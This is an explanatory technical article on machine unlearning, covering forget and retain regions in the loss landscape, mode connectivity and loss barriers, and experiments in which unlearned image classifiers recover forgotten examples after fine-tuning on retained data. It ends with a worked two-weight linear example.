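# The loss landscape of machine unlearning: how forget and retain regions overlap and why unlearned models return to their earlier state

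## Forget regions, retain regions and their overlap

Machine unlearning modifies a trained neural network so that it no longer reflects part of its training data. Reasons for doing this include copyright, outdated facts, hazardous knowledge and privacy laws such as the European Union's right to be forgotten. The surest way to remove the data is to train a new network without it, but this takes too much computation for large networks, so most methods adjust the existing one. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (Alon and Dar, 2025) accordingly defines unlearning as updating a trained model to forget specific training data without retraining from scratch.

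Unlearned networks often recover knowledge of the removed data after a little further training. One proposed explanation is that unlearning moves the weights only a short distance, within a region where the network still performs well on the retained data, and later training moves them back.

### Loss, data and models

A neural network computes its output from an input using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct answer. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This is about 0.01 if that probability is 99% and about 0.69 if it is 50%. Training lowers the average loss over many examples. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves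 the weights a little in the opposite direction.

Each point in parameter space is one complete setting of a network's weights. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25.5 million weights, so its parameter space has 25.5 million dimensions. The loss landscape assigns each point the network's average loss on a set of examples, much as a relief map assigns each place a height. Two sets of examples give two landscapes over the same parameter space, and a point can be low in one and high in the other.

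Unlearning divides the training data $D$ into the forget set $D_f$, the examples to remove, and the retain set $D_r$, the rest. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues) distinguishes three networks, written here as points in parameter space. The original model $\theta_o$ is trained on all of $D$. Applying an unlearning method to $\theta_o$ produces the unlearned model $\theta_u$. The retrained model $\theta_{rt}$ starts from a random initialization and trains on $D_r$ alone. It is the standard of comparison because the forget set never influenced it.

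Four methods recur in the experiments:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, stepping towards higher loss.
- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, by minimizing $L_r - L_f$, where $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the average losses on the two sets.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces plain ascent with a loss that penalizes agreement with the forget set.
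- Random relabeling gives the forget examples random labels and trains on those.

### Definitions of the regions

Fix two thresholds, $\varepsilon_r$ for the retain loss and $\varepsilon_f$ for the forget loss. The retain region is the set of parameter settings whose retain loss is at most the first threshold, and the forget region is the set whose forget loss is at most the second:

$$R=\{\theta : L_r(\theta)\le\varepsilon_r\},\qquad F=\{\theta : L_f(\theta)\le\varepsilon_f\}.$$

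The correlated region, or shared region, is the intersection of the retain and forget regions, $C=R\cap F$. A model in $C$ fits both the retain set and the forget set. A model in $R$ but outside $F$ fits the retain set and does badly on the forget set, which is what most unlearning methods try to achieve.

The name "forget region" can be misleading, because $F$ is where the model still fits the data to be removed. Some authors use similar terms for the opposite area, where forget loss is high and removal has succeeded. For example, *MCU* (2025) searches for unlearned models along a path through parameter space and identifies an "effective unlearning region" on that path. Most of that region would lie outside $F$ as defined above.

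"Correlated region" has no established definition in the unlearning literature. Papers instead describe shared basins, entanglement, and models that revert or roll back. A basin is, loosely, the valley around a minimum of the loss. The nearest precedent for treating the overlap as an intersection comes from work on language models trained in several rounds. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) tests straight paths between two such models and concludes that they probably reach minima in one basin, or at least that their optimal regions have "a substantial intersection". Both of those regions are for a single task, and the correlated region extends the idea to the separate losses on forget and retain data.

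Entanglement usually describes the data. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), it means that some retained examples correlate strongly with the forget set, so the model's performance on them is most likely to drop when a method removes that set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measures something closer to geometry, the cosine similarity between the gradients of forget and retain examples, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.990 for a small convolutional network and 0.999 for a ResNet at checkpoints before grokking, the late jump in generalization that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. At these checkpoints, a small step along the forget gradient raises both the forget loss and the retain loss, which makes it hard to leave $F$ in that direction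 without also leaving $R$. However, a gradient describes the loss only near one point, and the similarity doesn't measure how large the overlap is.

### Why the original model lies in the overlap

The original model comes from training on both sets together, and its place in $C$ follows almost from the arithmetic. If the forget set makes up a fraction $p$ of the training data, the average training loss is

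$$L(\theta)=(1-p)L_r(\theta)+pL_f(\theta).$$

*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) splits the training objective the same way, into a retain term and a forget term. Since neither loss can be negative, an average training loss of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees that $L_r\le\varepsilon/(1-p)$ and $L_f\le\varepsilon/p$. The guarantee is weaker for the smaller set. If the forget set is 1% of the training data ($p=0.01$) and the average training loss is 0.001, the retain loss is at most about 0.00101, but the forget loss could be as high as 0.1.

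Modern networks usually do much better than this bound requires because they are overparameterized, meaning they have enough weights to fit nearly every training example, including unusual ones. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports results for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the image collection Tiny-ImageNet, with a random 1% of the data as the forget set. The original model correctly classified 99.98% of the retain set, 99.96% of the forget set and 59.64% of unseen test images. The model is therefore deep inside both the retain and forget regions, even though it generalizes only moderately well.

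Earlier theoretical work defined the goal of unlearning as finding a minimizer of the loss over the retained data. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that in an overparameterized network the original model is already such a minimizer, so leaving the model unchanged would count as perfect unlearning under that definition.

The difficulty also affects the algorithms. If the original model fits every example exactly, each example's loss is zero, its minimum. For a smooth loss, the gradient on each example is then zero too, so any method that updates the weights by some combination of $\nabla L_r$ and $\nabla L_f$ leaves them unchanged. Block and colleagues therefore set a stricter target, the least complex model among all those that fit the retained data exactly.

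Real classifiers do not quite reach zero loss, so gradient ascent does change them in practice, though sometimes only slightly. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, a gradient-ascent method called NegGrad left forget accuracy at 99.72%, less than a quarter of a percentage point below that of the original model. Either vanishing gradients or a small step size would produce this result, and the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which was responsible.

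### Why leaving the forget region is an imperfect target

If low retain loss is not enough, the obvious fix is to require high forget loss as well. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) describe a good unlearned model as one with low loss on the retain set and high loss on the forget set. In terms of regions, the target is the part of $R$ outside $F$.

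The retrained model often fails this test because many training examples are typical: a network predicts them correctly whether or not it trained on them. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose forget examples at random from the airplane class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly because it had trained on thousands of other airplanes. Such a model has low forget loss and can lie inside $C$, next to models that did train on the forget set.

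On harder data, the retrained model classifies only part of the forget set correctly. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment its accuracy was 58.52% on the forget set and 59.54% on test images, a similarity we would expect if the forget examples were new to it. A model that got every forget example wrong would differ from the retrained model's forget-set accuracy by about 59 percentage points, compared with about 41 points for the original model before any unlearning. Raising the forget loss as far as possible can therefore take a network further from the retrained model than it was at the start.

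If the retrained model's forget loss is clearly higher than the original model's, $\varepsilon_f$ can be set between the two, so that any network in $F$ fits the forget set better than a model that never saw it. Without such a gap, as with typical examples, no threshold can separate the two models, and membership in $C$ is not evidence of retained influence. The models may still differ on other measures. Membership inference, for example, uses a model's behavior to predict whether an example was in its training data. One such test on Tiny-ImageNet scored 81.56% for the original model and 49.28% for the retrained model, where 50% is chance.

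*Loss is Not Behavior* argues that an unlearned model's outputs, and not only its losses or parameters, should match those of the retrained model. Two networks can have the same average loss and still make different mistakes. The criterion for a good match also depends on the purpose of unlearning. Alon and Dar found that how well unlearning methods performed varied with the network's width and with whether the aim was privacy or bias removal.

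Distance from the original model's minimum is not a reliable sign of successful unlearning. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) constructs a small classification problem whose landscape has a global minimum, where the original model sits, and a separate local minimum. The forget set consists of two positive examples. Retraining without them leaves the model in the same global minimum. Gradient descent-ascent, which like gradient difference lowers the retain loss while raising the forget loss, leads instead to the local minimum, where the boundary between the classes is wrong. The comparison is between the minimizers of the two objectives, so a different step size would not change it. This toy problem shows that correct unlearning does not always require moving to another basin.

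### Paths and barriers

To say whether two models share a region, it helps to look at the points between them. Mode connectivity is the existence of a path between two trained models along which the loss stays low. For endpoints $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, a path is a continuous curve $\phi(t)$ with $\phi(0)=\theta_1$ and $\phi(1)=\theta_2$. The simplest one is the straight line,

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\theta_1+t\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

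which averages the two networks weight by weight, in changing proportions.

The idea comes from Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), who trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and found simple curved paths of nearly constant loss between them, as reported in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. Felix Draxler and colleagues independently found the same thing at the same time. Error was much higher along straight lines between the same networks. For VGG-16, an older image classifier, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90% at the middle of the line, the same as guessing randomly among ten classes. For two more modern designs, the worst errors were 80% and 66%.

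Linear mode connectivity, the stricter condition that the straight line itself stays low, is due to Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They measured the barrier on the line as the highest error along it minus the mean error of the two ends:

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le t\le 1}E(\theta(t))-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big).$$

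They evaluated 30 evenly spaced points on each line and treated a barrier below 2% as none.

Their experiment also provides a baseline for unlearning. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. When they made the copies at initialization, error along the straight line between the finished networks' weights rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. This barrier disappeared when they made the copies after 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and after 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger image collection.

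An unlearned model shares all of the original model's training, whereas a retrained model shares at most its starting point. Even without knowing how well the unlearning worked, one should therefore expect a low-loss straight path from the original model to the unlearned model and a loss barrier between the original and the retrained model. The comparison is not exact, because both of Frankle and colleagues' copies kept training towards the same objective, while unlearning works against part of the original one.

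Unlearning also complicates the barrier itself, because there are two losses to follow. For two unlearned models, Cheng and Amiri require that at every point of the path

$$L_r(\phi(t))\le(1-t)L_r(\theta_1)+tL_r(\theta_2),$$
$$L_f(\phi(t))\ge(1-t)L_f(\theta_1)+tL_f(\theta_2).$$

A barrier is thus a rise in loss on the retain set and a fall in loss on the forget set. They measure a barrier as the largest rise above the worse endpoint, whereas Frankle and colleagues measure from the mean of the two endpoints.

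The choice of baseline for the barrier matters on a straight path from the original model to an unlearned one, because the ends differ by design. Suppose error on the forget set climbs steadily from 0% at the original model to 50% at the unlearned model. The barrier is 25 percentage points if measured from the mean of the ends, but zero if measured from the worse end. The retain loss is the informative one for this path. If it stays below $\varepsilon_r$ all along the path, then the path leaves $F$ but stays in $R$, so the two models are connected within $R$.

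### The hypothesis in four claims

The geometric explanation of why removed data come back combines four claims. Each needs its own evidence, because any one can be true while another is false.

**Closeness** means that the straight-line distance between the weights of the unlearned and original models, $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert$, is small relative to a reference such as the distance from the original model to the retrained one. Raw distances also depend on how a network scales its weights. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the weights without changing any output. Distances are therefore most meaningful between networks with the same architecture and training procedure.

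The two models are **connected** if a path of low retain loss, preferably a straight one, joins them. The distance between them doesn't determine this, because nearby models can have a ridge of high retain loss between them and distant models can have none.

**A pull back.** Later training pushes the unlearned model towards the original. Write $v=\theta_o-\theta_u$ for the return direction and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the loss that the later training minimizes. A small step of gradient descent from $\theta_u$ has a component towards the original model when

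$$-\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta_u)\cdot v>0.$$

Even if a path of low retain loss connects the unlearned model to the original, training on retain data need not move the model back along it. If the retain loss were perfectly flat along the straight path between them, its slope in the return direction would be zero, and training on retain data would not, to first order, move the model that way. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), plots of the retain loss around a language model before and after NPO look much alike. This is consistent with the model having stayed in the retain region, but it doesn't explain what would move the model back when later training contains no forget examples.

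Lost accuracy on the retain set is one possible reason that unlearned models return to their earlier state. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied plain gradient ascent to the language model Yi-6B, and retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to 54.0% even at the lowest learning rate they tried. Further training on retain data can repair this loss, and the shortest way to do so may be to undo the unlearning step.

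**Residual information.** The unlearned model's weights still encode the forget set, although its outputs no longer show it. Xu and colleagues describe such information as suppressed rather than erased. They call forgetting reversible when brief further training nearly restores the original performance on the forget set, and irreversible when a large loss remains. They also explain that a network's outputs may not reflect what its weights encode, because a small change near the output layer can ruin its answers while leaving its internal features intact.

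Recovery alone does not prove that information remained, because a network can also learn the forget set afresh, especially if later training includes some of it. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore give the retrained model the same further training as the unlearned one. An unlearning method passes their test if the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set ends up no higher than the retrained model's.

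## Image classifiers that recover forgotten examples from retain data alone

The relearning test compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, and retraining a large language model costs too much. Unlearning in language models usually aims to remove a topic or an ability, so nobody can list exactly which training examples carry it. The model may also infer missing facts from what it kept, and its score depends on how the tester words the questions. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided these problems by unlearning specific photographs in small image classifiers, which take about three hours to train on one graphics card.

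### The relearning experiment

The main experiment trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. Siddiqui and colleagues then chose 500 images to forget, either a tenth of the airplane class or 1% of the whole training set regardless of class. They gave each unlearning method 100 epochs to remove these images, at a tenth of the original learning rate.

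Relearning was much shorter and consisted of ten epochs on the retain set, mixed with 0, 10 or 100 of the forget images. With no forget images, this is retain-only fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues measured accuracy on test images and on forget images held out of relearning. The retrained model, which had started from the same random weights as the original, went through the same ten epochs.

They repeated the experiment with ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights, and with two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 500 training images each, and the forget set came from the apple class. Imagenette is a set of higher-resolution photographs.

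### Typical and atypical examples

The retrained model is a useful control only if it gets many of the forget images wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore selected images by a consistency score from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. The score estimates how likely a network is to classify an image correctly without having trained on it. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and random training sets $D$ of $n$ examples, it starts from

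$$C_n(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[P\big(f(x;D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\big],$$

where $f(x;D)$ is the label that a network trained on $D$ gives to $x$. Averaging $C_n$ over different training-set sizes gives the score.

A direct estimate for every image in CIFAR-10 would require more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks at each of several subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and used each network to score all the images left out of its subset. The lowest-scoring images were mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a bottle lying on its side. Networks often misclassified these even after training on 90% of the data, and sometimes did worse than chance. More training data can make predictions for an ambiguous image less accurate, because the regular examples pull the prediction towards another class.

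Atypical images, such as mislabeled photographs, make a good test because a network is unlikely to learn their labels from the retain set. If an unlearned model starts assigning a mislabeled photograph its listed label after training on retain data alone, it has probably kept some information about that photograph.

Typical images can't provide this evidence. When the forget set held the most consistent airplane images, every unlearned model classified essentially all of them correctly after relearning, as did the retrained model. Before relearning, random relabeling had pushed accuracy on these images far below the retrained model's. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* similarly reports that retrained networks often had relatively high accuracy on the forget set when it resembled part of the retain set.

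When the forget set was the least consistent airplanes, the retrained model classified slightly fewer than half of them correctly, so an unlearned model had plenty of room to do better.

### How much came back

Several methods initially seemed to work, lowering accuracy on the atypical airplanes to about 50%, close to the retrained model's accuracy. Fine-tuning on retain data alone then raised the unlearned models' accuracy on these airplanes to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy hardly changed. Adding 10 or 100 forget images to the fine-tuning data raised the retrained model's accuracy on the held-out airplanes only slightly.

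The same recovery occurred when the forget images came from all ten classes, where a bias towards one class could not produce it. Accuracy again reached nearly 100% for many methods, and the retrained model's stayed very low. This test was needed because every image in the earlier forget set has the label "airplane", so a network that merely answered "airplane" more often would score higher. In a separate test of coarsely rounded weights, networks that gave the same answer for every image scored 100% on the forget set.

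The effect was smaller on Imagenette. SCRUB, one of the vulnerable methods, left forget accuracy at 85.7%, and retain-only fine-tuning raised it to 93.4%. The retrained model's forget accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had not brought accuracy down to the retrained level before fine-tuning, so its final accuracy reflects both incomplete unlearning and recovery.

Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment once and report no error bars. A jump of 50 percentage points is unlikely to be noise, but small differences between methods could change on a second run.

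Siddiqui and colleagues applied a common privacy test, a simple form of membership inference based on each image's loss. It did little better than chance, at 51.6% for SCRUB and 55.0% for another vulnerable method, Circuit Breakers, compared with 52.2% for the retrained model. Only random relabeling stood out, at 94.8%. A more sophisticated attack might have found more. Still, networks whose losses revealed almost nothing about the forget set later recovered nearly all of it, which is good evidence that they had retained information about it.

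### Retain images and unseen images

Siddiqui and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning images have to come from the original training set. For SCRUB, they replaced the retain set with test images, which the network had never trained on, and with heavily compressed versions of those images. Forget accuracy still recovered, though somewhat less than with the retain set. The gap was clearest when the fine-tuning data included few or no forget images, and it shrank as more were added.

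Images from the original training set work better, but they are not essential. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, because the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so ten passes through it take about a fifth as many steps as ten passes through the training set. The rest may arise because the gradients of retain examples point back towards the original model, but testing this would require measuring those gradients directly.

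### Which methods failed

The most vulnerable methods all train on the forget images directly. SCRUB trains the network to keep its original outputs on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set. Circuit Breakers does much the same with the network's internal activations. Random relabeling, in the version used here, drew a new random label for each forget image at every step. Classifiers unlearned with NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference that alternates between the retain and forget losses, also recovered nearly everything they had forgotten.

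Two existing methods resisted recovery better, and neither uses the forget images. Catastrophic forgetting, here the name of a method, fine-tunes the network on the retain set with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. L1-Sparse instead penalizes the weights' absolute values. Fine-tuning on the retain set without such a penalty failed to remove the forget images.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried TAR, a method that trains language models to resist later tampering by simulating it during training. They applied TAR to networks that had already been unlearned with another method, and it added no resistance.

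The gap between methods was wider when the forget images came from all classes, but their order stayed the same.

### Distance and the straight line

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that some unlearned models were vulnerable because they had not moved far enough from the original model in parameter space, and took two measurements to check.

The simpler measure is the straight-line distance $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_o\rVert$ between the unlearned and original weights. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabeling moved the network only a little. Catastrophic forgetting and L1-Sparse moved it further, and networks that moved further generally recovered less of the forget set.

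For the other, they plotted accuracy on the test, retain and forget sets along the straight line between the original and unlearned models. There was no barrier between the original model and SCRUB's, but there was one between the original and the models produced by catastrophic forgetting, L1-Sparse and retraining. SCRUB appears to leave the forget region and stop a short distance outside it, while staying connected to the original model within the retain region.

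Both measurements describe the network before relearning, so they don't show whether relearning moves the weights back towards the original model or into a different part of the forget region.

### Three methods that change the weights

Siddiqui and colleagues built two methods that push a network's weights away from the original, on the idea that distance would make it more resistant to relearning. They also adapted a third method, which creates a loss barrier between the two networks.

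**Weight distortion** adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. Across 11 million weights, this noise moves the network a distance of about $0.02\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$ before fine-tuning begins.

**Distance regularization**, which they call Weight Dist Reg, rewards distance during training. With $\lambda$ setting the strength of the reward, the objective has the form

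$$\min_\theta\; L_r(\theta)-\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_o\rVert.$$

**Connectivity-based fine-tuning**, or CBFT, keeps the retain loss low at the unlearned model but raises the loss halfway along the straight line to the original:

$$\min_\theta\; L_r(\theta)-0.001\,L\!\left(\frac{\theta+\theta_o}{2}\right).$$

Here $L$ covers both retain and forget images. The method ignores the second term once the midpoint loss exceeds 50, because otherwise the network could keep lowering the objective by raising that loss. Researchers originally used CBFT to train networks that recognize the same objects by different features.

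On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, weight distortion and distance regularization moved the network's weights furthest from their original values and resisted relearning best. The table shows accuracy on atypical forget images before and after retain-only fine-tuning, for weight distortion and catastrophic forgetting at different amounts of unlearning.

| Epochs of unlearning | Catastrophic forgetting, before | Catastrophic forgetting, after | Weight distortion, before | Weight distortion, after |
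|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 53.3% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Unlearning for 100 epochs took about two and a half hours, nearly as long as training from scratch, so a method that needs that many epochs has little advantage over retraining. Catastrophic forgetting needed all 100, while weight distortion achieved almost its full effect in one.

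Even weight distortion doesn't quite pass Siddiqui and colleagues' test, because its forget accuracy ended near 59%, while the retrained model's stayed just under 50%. Some of the rise in forget accuracy may reflect a general recovery from the noise, since test accuracy also rose, from 86.0% to 89.6%.

Distance regularization became vulnerable on ResNet-34. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect poor tuning, since they reused the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18. If they are right, the distance reached in that run should be small, but they report distances only for ResNet-18.

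### Why the barrier protected less

CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods, yet models unlearned with it still recovered more of the forget set than those unlearned with weight distortion or distance regularization. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that this happens because CBFT acts on the network's outputs and changes the weights only indirectly. The unlearned model stayed relatively close to the original, and they conclude that distance from the original predicts resistance to recovery more reliably than the barrier does.

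Geometry also gives a reason to expect this, because in a space of 11 million dimensions, later training can go around a barrier on the straight line between the unlearned and original models, much as Garipov and colleagues' curved paths did. The network also doesn't have to return to the original model, since it can recover the images by reaching any point in the forget region.

CBFT was not always weak, however. On CIFAR-100 it showed significant resistance, so the ranking of distance above barriers rests mainly on CIFAR-10.

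### The cost in test accuracy

The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. After 100 epochs of unlearning, weight distortion scored 86.0% on test images and catastrophic forgetting 88.2%. After one epoch of catastrophic forgetting, a network scored 93.8% but still classified every forget image correctly.

Retain-only fine-tuning recovered part of this loss, bringing weight distortion to 89.6% and catastrophic forgetting to 92.8%. However, forget accuracy for catastrophic forgetting also rose by 24 percentage points.

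This trade-off is unsurprising if these methods damage the whole network and then repair what the retain set can repair. Weight distortion and distance regularization never use the forget images, so the damage isn't aimed at those images. The network may lose the atypical images simply because the retain set does little to restore them. It would also lose other useful features that the retain set supports only weakly.

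### Does distance cause the resistance?

The comparison across methods shows only a correlation, and the methods differ in more than distance. The vulnerable methods train on the forget images, while catastrophic forgetting, L1-Sparse and the two distance-based methods do not. The resistant methods also have lower test accuracy. About a dozen methods, with one run each, are too few to separate these factors.

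The interventions are better evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues took networks already unlearned with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers and added a second phase of distance regularization, which made them substantially more resistant to recovering the forget images. This phase also trains on retain data, but retain training alone makes these networks recover the forget images, so the added distance term probably explains the improvement.

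But a term that increases distance also changes what the network computes, as weight distortion shows. Kaiming initialization, a common way of choosing starting weights, gives a layer with $n$ inputs per unit random weights of standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$. In the widest layers of ResNet-18, which hold most of the network's weights, $n$ is 4,608 and the standard deviation is about 0.021. Weight distortion adds noise of almost exactly this size, so in those layers it is close to adding a fresh random initialization to the trained weights.

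In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) propose judging unlearning by how long a network takes to relearn, using changes in both weights and predictions. Their unlearning method repeatedly averages the current weights with randomly initialized ones, which they describe as a combination of weight decay and noise. After enough repetitions, the network is statistically the same as an untrained one.

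An unlearned model's distance from the original model's weights does not by itself determine how fast it recovers forgotten images. Reordering the hidden units in a layer of a neural network does not affect its output if their connections to the next layer are reordered to match. Shuffling the hidden units of a network unlearned by SCRUB in this way would produce a copy that is far from the original model but gives the same answers as the unlearned network. Standard training algorithms apply the same rule to every unit, so further training on the same data would change both networks in the same way, apart from the order of their units, and the copy would recover the forget images exactly as fast.

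Distance alone therefore cannot make removal last. It can still be a useful indicator of lasting removal among networks that start from the original and move away through training or noise, if moving further usually means overwriting more of what the network stored. Later work disputes that this extends to other networks and methods.

### Barriers from training noise

The barrier between the original and retrained models may have nothing to do with the forget set, so it may not show that a successfully unlearned model should also be separated from the original by one. Frankle and colleagues trained networks from the same starting weights, with the same data in different orders, and found a barrier between them even though neither had forgotten anything.

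Two networks can end up in different regions of the loss landscape even when they see the same data in the same order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of ResNet-20 on identical sequences of CIFAR-10 images, with all other randomness removed. Changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier between the finished networks. The same change made after just 0.5% of training had much less effect.

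Removing the forget set disturbs training at least as early. The original model trained on batches of 128 images, and 1% of the training images belong to the forget set, so its first batch had about a 72% chance of including at least one forget image. The original and retrained runs would therefore usually diverge from the first step, even if everything else matched.

The right control is a second network trained on all 50,000 images from the same starting weights, with the data in a different order. If the barrier between the two full-data networks is as high as the barrier to the retrained model, the barrier to the retrained model is not evidence about forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues report no such control in the main text or appendices. Frankle and colleagues' experiment is the closest substitute, but it used a smaller network and a different training procedure.

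Those details could make a network more or less sensitive to small changes. Kwok and colleagues found that the Adam optimizer and weight decay, both of which Siddiqui and colleagues used, increased sensitivity, while wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate reduced it. ResNet-18 is much wider than ResNet-20, and Siddiqui and colleagues used a low learning rate. However, even the most stable combination that Kwok and colleagues tried did not eliminate barriers after a change at the start of training.

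The objection is weaker for barriers between the original and unlearned models, because unlearning begins after the original has finished training, when networks are much more stable. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, changes made halfway through training left a barrier only when they were about 10% of the initialization scale. Ordinary training noise is therefore unlikely to explain the barrier for catastrophic forgetting. That barrier probably comes from the strong weight decay. SCRUB showed no barrier, which is expected regardless of how well it worked.

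Distance between weights has a similar problem as a standard. Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 on all the data, separating them after 3% of training. The copies had no barrier between them, yet they ended more than half as far apart as a network travels during its entire training. Frankle and colleagues warn that this distance has no clear interpretation, because it may not reflect any difference in what the networks do.

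Distance and barrier height may not be independent measurements in small image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues found a strong relationship between them for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but little or no relationship for language models after fine-tuning. The agreement between distance and barriers in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment is therefore weaker support than two separate lines of evidence would be. CBFT is informative because it separates the two measurements, producing a high barrier at a short distance.

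### Barriers from the averaging itself

Some of a barrier's height can also come from the way researchers average two networks. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that hidden units in an averaged network respond much less strongly to differences between inputs. If two matching units have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\operatorname{Var}(X_1).$$

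Matched units in separately trained networks typically had a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging them reduces the variance by 30% in the first layer. This reduction tends to compound in deeper layers, until the last layers hardly distinguish one image from another. When Jordan and colleagues rescaled the units to restore their normal variance, the barrier between two matched ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 fell by 90%, to 1.5%.

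This loss of variation affects Siddiqui and colleagues' plots because their networks use batch normalization, which scales each unit's activity using a stored mean and variance. They averaged these stored values along with the weights. The mixed network's units vary less than these averages imply, so the scaling does not correct the lost variation. Remeasuring the mean and variance at each point on the line would correct much of it. The plots therefore probably exaggerate the barrier to the retrained model, whose units have had a whole training run to diverge from the original's. The barrier to a lightly changed network such as SCRUB's should be almost unaffected, because its units still correlate closely with the original's.

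Barriers may also arise because two networks order their hidden units differently. Ito, Yamada and colleagues, in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, recount that earlier work joined independently trained networks by low-loss straight paths after reordering their units, provided the networks were wide enough (32 times the usual width for ResNet-20). Unit order is less likely to explain a barrier between networks with the same starting weights, such as the original and retrained models here. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the units in their pairs of ResNet-20s, and it did not lower the barriers. They conclude that such networks probably differ in what they compute, even though the difference began with one weight.

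## Whether later training retraces the unlearning step

Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments do not show which way the weights moved while the image classifiers recovered forgotten photographs. The movement and its cause are easy to follow in a model with only two weights.

### A model with two weights

A linear model multiplies each part of an input by a weight and adds the results, so its prediction is $w\cdot x$. Let the retain set be the single input $x_r=(1,0)$ and the forget set the single input $x_f=(0.6,0.8)$. Both inputs have length 1 and target 1. Only the weights $w_o=(1,0.5)$ fit both exactly. Fitting $x_r$ requires the first weight to be 1, and fitting $x_f$ then requires the second to be 0.5, because $0.6\times 1+0.8\times 0.5=1$.

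An unlearning method that trains on the forget example alone moves the weights along $x_f$, the direction in which the forget prediction changes fastest. Taking that prediction from 1 to 0 gives

$$w_u=(1,\,0.5)-(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.4,\,-0.3).$$

The same step lowers the retain prediction from 1 to 0.4. Fine-tuning on retain data alone restores it to 1 by raising the first weight, the only one that affects the retain prediction. The weights end at $(1,-0.3)$. This also raises the forget prediction from 0 to $0.6\times 1-0.8\times 0.3=0.36$, although fine-tuning used no forget examples.

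The share of the forget prediction that recovers depends on the cosine $c$ between the forget and retain inputs. If unlearning lowers the forget prediction by 1, it lowers the retain prediction by $c$. Repairing the retain prediction moves the weights a distance $c$ along $x_r$, which raises the forget prediction by $c\times c$. The recovered share is therefore $c^2$, which is 0.36 at a cosine of 0.6 and 0.90 at 0.95.

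Fine-tuning moves this model only part of the way back to the original, retracing the part of the unlearning step that lay along the retain input. The return direction is $v=w_o-w_u=(0.6,0.8)$ and the weights move by $(0.6,0)$, so the distance to the original falls from 1 to 0.8. The second weight stays at $-0.3$ because the loss on the retain example doesn't depend on it.

A different edit survives further training on the retain example. Lowering the second weight by 1.25 gives $(1,-0.75)$, which also predicts 0 for the forget example. This edit is at right angles to the retain input, so the retain prediction is still exactly 1. The retain loss and its gradient are therefore zero, and further training leaves the weights unchanged. However, this edit requires a longer step, 1.25 instead of 1. For inputs of length 1 with cosine $c$ between them, the step length is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, or 3.2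 at a cosine of 0.95.

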